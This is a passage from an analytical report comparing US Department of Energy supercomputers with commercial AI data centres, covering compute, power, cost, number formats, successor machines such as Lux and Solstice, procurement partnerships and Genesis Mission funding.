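| Colossus 2 | August 2026 | About 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Stargate Abilene (used by OpenAI) | November 2026 | At least 302,400 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

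The costs for DOE's machines come from Pilz and colleagues. They call Frontier and El Capitan the most expensive government projects, which implies that Aurora cost no more than they did. The 2026 figures for the commercial sites come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and *AI data centers updates*.

DOE's power figures are what the machines drew during the HPL test, while the 2026 commercial figures are capacity. Epoch AI says that sites typically average 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. The commercial figures are also estimates, based partly on satellite photographs of cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). The cost figures also use different methods. Epoch AI's newer one gives $10.5 billion for Colossus 1 in early 2025, compared with $7 billion in the older study.

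DOE doesn't seem to have overpaid. El Capitan cost about $13,000 per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 1 cost $35,000 by the older method. Pilz and colleagues note that public buyers often get larger discounts. DOE trails commercial AI companies mainly because it spends much less.

### One site or a whole fleet

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s across all its sites at the end of 2025, most of it rented from cloud companies. Epoch derived this estimate from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that OpenAI had disclosed, using assumptions about which chips were installed. DOE's three machines together come to about 6 per cent of that total.

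Adding DOE's machines together favors DOE in this comparison, though, because no one could easily train a single model on all of them. They are in three states and use three different kinds of GPU, and one of them is classified. AI companies can sometimes train one model across several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5.

### What the totals miss

An AI company can give most of a cluster to one model for months, while DOE divides its open machines among many research projects. A project with 5 per cent of Frontier's time has the equivalent of about 760 H100s, averaged over the year. Companies also divide their sites. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2, and AI companies need chips to run finished models for customers.

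DOE's machines have relatively fast networks because simulations, like demanding AI work, exchange data constantly. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Clusters*, warn that some clusters lack the networking that the most demanding AI work needs. Between nodes, Frontier has about 65 GB/s of bandwidth per H100-equivalent, compared with 50 GB/s in a typical H100 cluster. Frontier is much weaker inside the node, where tensor parallelism puts its heaviest traffic. The eight H100s in a standard server can exchange data at 450 GB/s in each direction, compared with 50 to 100 GB/s for Frontier's GPUs.

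Software for AMD and Intel chips is a modest handicap on ordinary models. Pilz and colleagues assume that commercial training runs reach 40 per cent of peak speed, and runs on Frontier reached 27 to 38 per cent. The handicap is larger for mixture-of-experts models, which reached 5 per cent in the X-MoE test. The greater burden may be on researchers' time, because they have to write and debug code that Nvidia users get ready-made. Anthropic has run much of its work on Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so a developer can manage without Nvidia if someone pays for the software.

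Secure operation is worth a lot to DOE, but chip counts don't measure it. Weapons designers could hardly move their data to a site that rents its chips to several companies. This security also means that outside researchers get no use of El Capitan's 46,000 H100-equivalents. Lockwood thinks security is weaker on DOE's open machines. He calls the usual ways of working on supercomputers "outdated, insecure, and inefficient" and wants the department to adopt commercial systems for security and login.

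The ranking can reverse in 64-bit arithmetic (FP64). El Capitan's peak for ordinary FP64 work is about 61 teraflop/s per GPU. The peak for Nvidia's B300, one of the main chips in the newest AI data centres, is about 1.3, because Nvidia gave the space on the chip to low-precision arithmetic. Meta's site in Aiken had 58,300 B300s in November 2026, according to Epoch AI. That gives it three times El Capitan's AI computing power but less than a thirtieth of its FP64 peak.

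### Does the gap matter?

Lockwood argues that it does, because DOE can no longer shape the chip market. The FASST bill proposed $2.4 billion a year, which also had to cover staff and research centres. That is far less than the $50 billion that OpenAI alone expected to spend on computing in 2026, according to testimony from its president, Greg Brockman, reported by Epoch AI.

He also thinks DOE buys too slowly. It asked for bids on Frontier in 2018, and the machine first appeared on the TOP500 in June 2022. He contrasts this with xAI and Nvidia, which went from the first rack of a cluster to the first job in under three weeks. That comparison is unfair because it compares installing a cluster with a whole procurement that included a new chip. Epoch AI's timeline for Colossus 1 offers a better comparison, and DOE is still far slower. Builders started converting an old factory in April 2024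 and had 100,000 H100s working by early September.

Lockwood recommends that DOE follow the AI industry wherever possible. DOE usually starts by requiring FP64, and he would have it ask instead, "what will it take to achieve the desired outcomes using BFLOAT16?" (another name for BF16). Lockwood works in AI infrastructure, an industry that would gain if DOE bought standard AI hardware, though he says the opinions are his own.

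Some evidence supports his approach. IT-Online reports that El Capitan runs HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision test, 9.2 times as fast as HPL. The result is still accurate to 64-bit precision. But the test solves one dense, well-behaved set of equations, so the computer can check its answer and correct the error. A simulation that takes millions of small steps often has no such check.

Many simulations would gain little from faster arithmetic. The HPCG benchmark imitates the sparse, memory-heavy calculations common in physics codes. El Capitan scores 17.4 petaflop/s on it, less than 1 per cent of its HPL speed, because the chips spend most of their time waiting for data. In *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, Dongarra, Reed and Gannon also name energy and data movement, rather than peak speed, as the main constraints on scientific computing. Shorter numbers could still help, because a 16-bit number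 needs a quarter of the memory traffic of a 64-bit one, but scientists would have to work out which numbers they can safely shorten in each code.

The case for keeping FP64 is strongest for nuclear weapons simulations. Without test explosions, the laboratories can't check by experiment whether a rounding error mattered. Rewriting a trusted weapons code for BF16 would mean validating it again against old test data. For this work, a data centre full of B300s is a poor substitute for El Capitan, however many H100s it is equivalent to.

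This need leaves DOE dependent on a vendor willing to keep making FP64 chips. AMD's *The Genesis Mission* promises "rich native support" for FP64 and calls its accuracy essential for science, though AMD has an obvious interest in selling to DOE. Lockwood suggests that where science really needs different hardware, DOE should join with other buyers to create a market large enough to support it. If he is right about the department's buying power, DOE may have to do this just to keep getting the kind of chip it already has.

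## What is being built to follow them?

DOE plans at least eight new supercomputers, including three AI machines for the Genesis Mission. The first of the three, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026 with about two-thirds of Frontier's AI speed. The largest, Solstice, would have more than three times the AI speed of Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan combined, but Argonne says it is still in early development.

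### What FASST asked for

Rick Stevens, a computer scientist at Argonne, set the yearly targets for FASST's computers in *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, a briefing from May 2024. The targets are for US fiscal years, which end on 30 September.

| Fiscal year | AI exaflop/s (format not stated) | Science models trained or updated | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 | 3 | 1,000 |
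| 2027 | 100 | 6 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 200 | 8 | 5,000 |
| 2029 | 500 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 2030 | 1,000 | 12 | 20,000 |

These were a planner's targets, and Congress never funded them.

Stevens wanted DOE to train about ten large models a year on machines "distinct from general HPC". Otherwise, he warned, AI would end up "cannibalizing" the leadership computing facilities, where simulations already compete for time. The amount of compute needed supports his warning. Ten models like the trillion-parameter example in the section on training would need 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. To train them all in a year, DOE's machines would have to sustain 38 exaflop/s. If they ran at 32 per cent of peak, they would need a combined BF16 peak of about 120 exaflop/s. Frontier's is 15.1 exaflop/s, so it could train roughly one such model a year if it did nothing else.

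Stevens asked for 200 AI exaflop/s for training at a few sites, and another 200 for inference (running finished models) on thousands of servers at about ten sites. He also warned that preparing the data could delay the whole programme. His five-year goal was 1,000 trillion tokens. By his figures, GPT-4 had used about 15 trillion.

The number format he had in mind matters a lot. He described 200 AI exaflop/s as ten times what the exascale machines then had, which puts them at 20. That is close to Frontier's BF16 peak and to the 23 that Frontier and Aurora together score on HPL-MxP, so he was probably thinking of something like 16-bit arithmetic. But he also wanted 1,000 exaflop/s from 100 MW of power. According to Nvidia, 100 MW is enough for 40,000 of its new Rubin GPUs, which would deliver 160 exaflop/s in dense BF16, 700 in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) and 1,400 in 4-bit (FP4), so even these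 chips would meet that goal only in 4-bit arithmetic.

### The successors

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Suppliers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | 4,000+ AMD MI355X | AMD, HPE, Oracle | Open |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | HPE, AMD | Delivery due in 2028 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia, Oracle | In development |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Rubin | Nvidia, Oracle | In development |
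| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Dell, Nvidia | In preparation |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | HPE, Nvidia | Full deployment due in 2027 and 2028 |

The eighth machine is Argonne's ALCF-4, for which DOE has published little more than a name.

**Lux.** The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) lists more than 4,000 GPUs in Lux, with a combined speed of 20 exaflop/s in FP8 and 40 in FP4. That count fits the listed speeds, though Lockwood's notes give 10,000 GPUs. AMD's recent chips run half as fast in BF16 as in FP8, so Lux should reach about 10 exaflop/s in BF16 with a tenth as many GPUs as Frontier. Each GPU has 288 GB of memory, enough at 16 bytes per parameter to hold the training state of a model with 18 billion parameters, compared with 4 billion for a Frontier tile.

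Lux is much weaker at simulation. It entered the November 2026 TOP500 in 14th place with 0.221 exaflop/s, about a sixth of Frontier's score. The two machines share a file system, so a team with time on both can run a simulation on Frontier and then use Lux to train a model on the results.

Lux's opening date slipped several times. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) announced the system in October 2025 for "early 2026". By May the laboratory was aiming for July, and in July an AMD press release carried in StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026) gave October as the expected start for funded projects. Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that Lux was live by 20 November.

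**Discovery**, a general-purpose machine for simulation and AI, will replace Frontier. HPE will build it with AMD's next generation of CPUs and GPUs. ORNL promises "significantly greater performance than Frontier" in every part of the system but gives no figure. A Department of Energy timeline from early 2026 shows a sixth year of operation for Frontier. Frontier entered service in 2022 but opened to general users only in April 2023, so its sixth year would end in 2028 or 2029, around the time Discovery is due. If Discovery were long delayed, Oak Ridge would have to run Frontier for longer or leave its simulation users without a flagship machine.

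**Equinox and Solstice.** Nvidia (2025) announced the Argonne pair with Oracle in October 2025, planning 10,000 Blackwell GPUs in Equinox by mid-2026, followed by 100,000 in Solstice. In May 2026 Nvidia said that Equinox was "being stood up now" and that Solstice would use its newer Rubin chips instead. ALCF describes both as "still in early stages of development", but the description is undated. Equinox evidently missed its original deadline, because Amir called Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. Nvidia also named three other systems, Tara, Minerva and Janus, but gave almost no detail.

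Nvidia chips should spare Argonne's researchers much of the debugging that slowed AuroraGPT. Aurora will probably outlast Frontier, because it opened to researchers nearly two years later, in January 2025. DOE's timeline shows ALCF-4 as Argonne's next general-purpose machine.

DOE chose Dell to build Doudna for the computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which runs smaller jobs for thousands of scientists. Doudna will succeed Perlmutter. DOE's timeline includes an extension for Perlmutter and an early-access system called Cech, on which users can prepare their codes.

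**Mission and Vision** belong to NNSA, which owns El Capitan. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) says that Los Alamos was to receive its first Vera Rubin CPU server for testing in the summer of 2026. DOE doesn't seem to have announced a successor to El Capitan itself, which is unsurprising because it commissioned the machine only in 2024.

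### Is Solstice a 5,000-exaflop/s machine?

The claim comes from Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president for supercomputing, who spoke beside Energy Secretary Chris Wright at a conference on 7 May 2026. Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century* quotes him as saying that 100,000 of the new GPUs come to "5,000 exaflops", five times the entire TOP500 list. He didn't name a number format, but it can't have been the 64-bit arithmetic used for the TOP500 ranking. His comparison implies that the list totals 1,000 exaflops, and its fastest machine scores only 2.2 in that format, with most scoring far less.

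Nvidia's specifications for the Rubin GPU settle the question.

| Format | One Rubin GPU | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 50 petaflop/s | 5,000 exaflop/s |
| FP4, dense | 35 petaflop/s | 3,500 exaflop/s |
| FP8, dense | 17.5 petaflop/s | 1,750 exaflop/s |
| BF16, dense | 4 petaflop/s | 400 exaflop/s |
| FP64 | 0.033 petaflop/s | 3.3 exaflop/s |

Buck's number matches the sparse FP4 speed, the highest in the table, which Nvidia lists for inference, not training. For training in BF16, Solstice would reach 400 exaflop/s. Nvidia had advertised 2,200 exaflop/s for the original Blackwell version of the two Argonne machines. That works out at 20 petaflop/s per GPU, which is also a sparse FP4 figure.

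Even 400 exaflop/s is twice FASST's target for fiscal 2028 and four-fifths of its 2029 target. If Stevens would have accepted FP8, Solstice alone would pass the 2030 target. By the 8-bit measure that Epoch AI uses for commercial sites, Solstice would equal about 880,000 H100s, or 60 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity in late November 2026.

DOE is behind on the earlier targets. Lux meets the 2026 target of 20 exaflop/s only in FP8, and it opened about seven weeks after the fiscal year ended. Equinox should add about 25 exaflop/s in BF16, at 2.5 petaflop/s per Blackwell GPU. That would bring the two machines to 35 exaflop/s, well short of the 100 that Stevens wanted by September 2027. Meeting that target depends on a large part of Solstice arriving within ten months.

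Electricity may be the harder problem. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* described the Blackwell version of Solstice as a 200 MW system. At Nvidia's ratio of 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 MW, the new version would need 250 MW, more than six times the power Aurora drew in its HPL run.

The FP64 row shows an improvement for simulation. Nvidia had cut FP64 speed to 1.3 teraflop/s in its B300 chip, but Rubin raises it to 33, about half the speed of El Capitan's chip. Solstice would have a higher theoretical FP64 peak than El Capitan, 3.3 exaflop/s against 2.8, although DOE is buying it for AI.

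### Buying a machine or making a deal

DOE bought its exascale machines through long competitions. Frontier went from bids in 2018 to the TOP500 list in 2022, while Lux reached the list less than 13 months after DOE announced it. Wright described the new approach in GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026), saying "we don't go through a long process". He said the government will no longer design or build the biggest machines.

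Under this model, the supplier provides some of the money. Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at Oak Ridge, told GovCIO Media that the laboratory is leasing Lux from AMD rather than buying it. Oak Ridge runs the machine and provides the data, space, power and cooling. DOE hasn't given up competitions altogether, since it chose Discovery through one.

Lockwood had argued in 2024 that DOE should buy supercomputers faster, using Frontier as his example. If DOE had insisted on a working machine by 2020, he argued, it would have been smaller, but scientists would have had two more years of use from it. Or DOE could have started the purchase in 2020 and still taken delivery in 2022 by choosing chips that were nearly ready, which would have avoided some of the risks and contract changes. He also wanted DOE to avoid the heavy oversight and long reviews that come before a large one-off purchase. He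 admitted that buying this way costs more for the same performance, but AI companies bet that getting results sooner is worth it.

Lux is close to his second option. It took one year instead of four largely because AMD was already selling the MI355X when DOE announced the machine. Lux also has a tenth as many GPUs as Frontier, so the comparison somewhat overstates the new model's advantage.

Lockwood's argument works well for AI, where hardware goes out of date quickly. Within six months of Nvidia announcing Solstice, the switch to Rubin raised the machine's planned BF16 speed by about 60 per cent with the same number of GPUs. But that gain came from waiting for a newer chip, which is what Lockwood criticised DOE for doing with Frontier. His argument is weaker for simulation, because DOE's early commitment and research money helped AMD develop Frontier's processors, and a department that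 only buys finished products gives up that influence. NNSA seems to agree. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, says it is "codesigning" Mission and Vision with HPE and Nvidia "from the ground up".

The cost of the partnerships is hard to judge. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) puts the deal for Lux and Discovery at $1 billion. That figure combines a leased machine, Lux, with a purchased one, Discovery, so it doesn't show what Oak Ridge pays for Lux or whether buying it would have been cheaper. The funding for Solstice is even less clear. After the announcement, Lockwood wrote that it was unclear who was paying for it or where it would go. Argonne has since confirmed that it is a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle, which only partly answers his question.

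DOE also gives up computing time on Lux. Half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission. That share is equivalent to running 200 nodes around the clock, or about 4 exaflop/s in BF16, a fifth of FASST's target for 2026. OLCF reserves the other half for paying users, including AMD. AMD will use some of that time for its own development and testing and help outside customers use more of it. Newcomers must commit to at least 175,000 node-hours over six months.

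DOE's defence is that it gets the machine sooner and still runs it. Tourassi calls Lux "a true co-investment model". Stephen Streiffer, Oak Ridge's director, argues that the laboratories do more than house the machines, because they contribute curated data and experience of running large systems. Lux has the same security controls as Frontier, which allow export-controlled data. Oak Ridge plans stricter controls that would also allow medical records and data covered by arms-trade rules. These answers are reasonable for a machine that laboratory staff run inside a national laboratory. They would be less reassuring for Solstice if Oracle or Nvidia ran it, and DOE has said much less about how that machine will work.

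Dependence on suppliers is a bigger worry in the long run. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for Equinox, Solstice, Doudna, Mission and Vision. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026) reports that Nvidia is also involved in more than 170 of the Genesis Mission's first-phase projects and all 14 of its second-phase challenges. DOE would find it difficult to bargain hard with a company that is its main chip supplier, a donor and a research partner. AMD's two machines at Oak Ridge at least give DOE an alternative.

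### Where the money comes from

The FASST bill proposed $2.4 billion a year, but the Genesis Mission, according to Lockwood, launched with no additional money. In December 2025 DOE announced $320 million for the mission, though he points out that much of this funding predated it. The total included $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running scientific computing programme, and $16 million for DIII-D, a fusion experiment. In March 2026 DOE offered another $293 million for research projects. As Lockwood understands it, the department took this money from its offices' existing research budgets and made them compete to get it back.

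Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds. Lockwood is clearly right about at least part of the first package, since SciDAC and DIII-D are much older than Genesis. His account of the $293 million is harder to check from outside.

Larger sums followed in July 2026, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). DOE named its first 278 projects the same week, and its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) put the first-year total at 297. Most of these projects are small. First-phase awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and second-phase awards are worth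 $6 million to $15 million over three years.

Companies have mostly offered services instead of cash. EconoTimes reports that 70 partners have committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to AI models and other support. Nvidia's share is $1 billion over five years. Microsoft promised $60 million, of which $40 million is credit on its cloud. Companies generally value such gifts at their own prices, so the gifts probably cost them less than the stated amounts.

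Stevens wanted DOE to train about ten frontier models a year, but Gil says that under the mission the laboratories will adapt existing models with their own data and specialist knowledge rather than try to build leading models independently. Adapting a model takes far less computing than training one from scratch, but 40,000 laboratory scientists and engineers using AI every day need a great deal of inference. Gil estimates that about 75 per cent of the tokens they use will have to come from open models hosted by outside providers, to keep costs down. For inference, dense FP4 and FP8 speeds are a fairer measure of a machine than BF16, and by that measure Solstice looks better placed than it does against FASST's training targets. Demand will also grow if, as Gil expects, 15 federal agencies bring their own researchers and funding to the platform in 2027.
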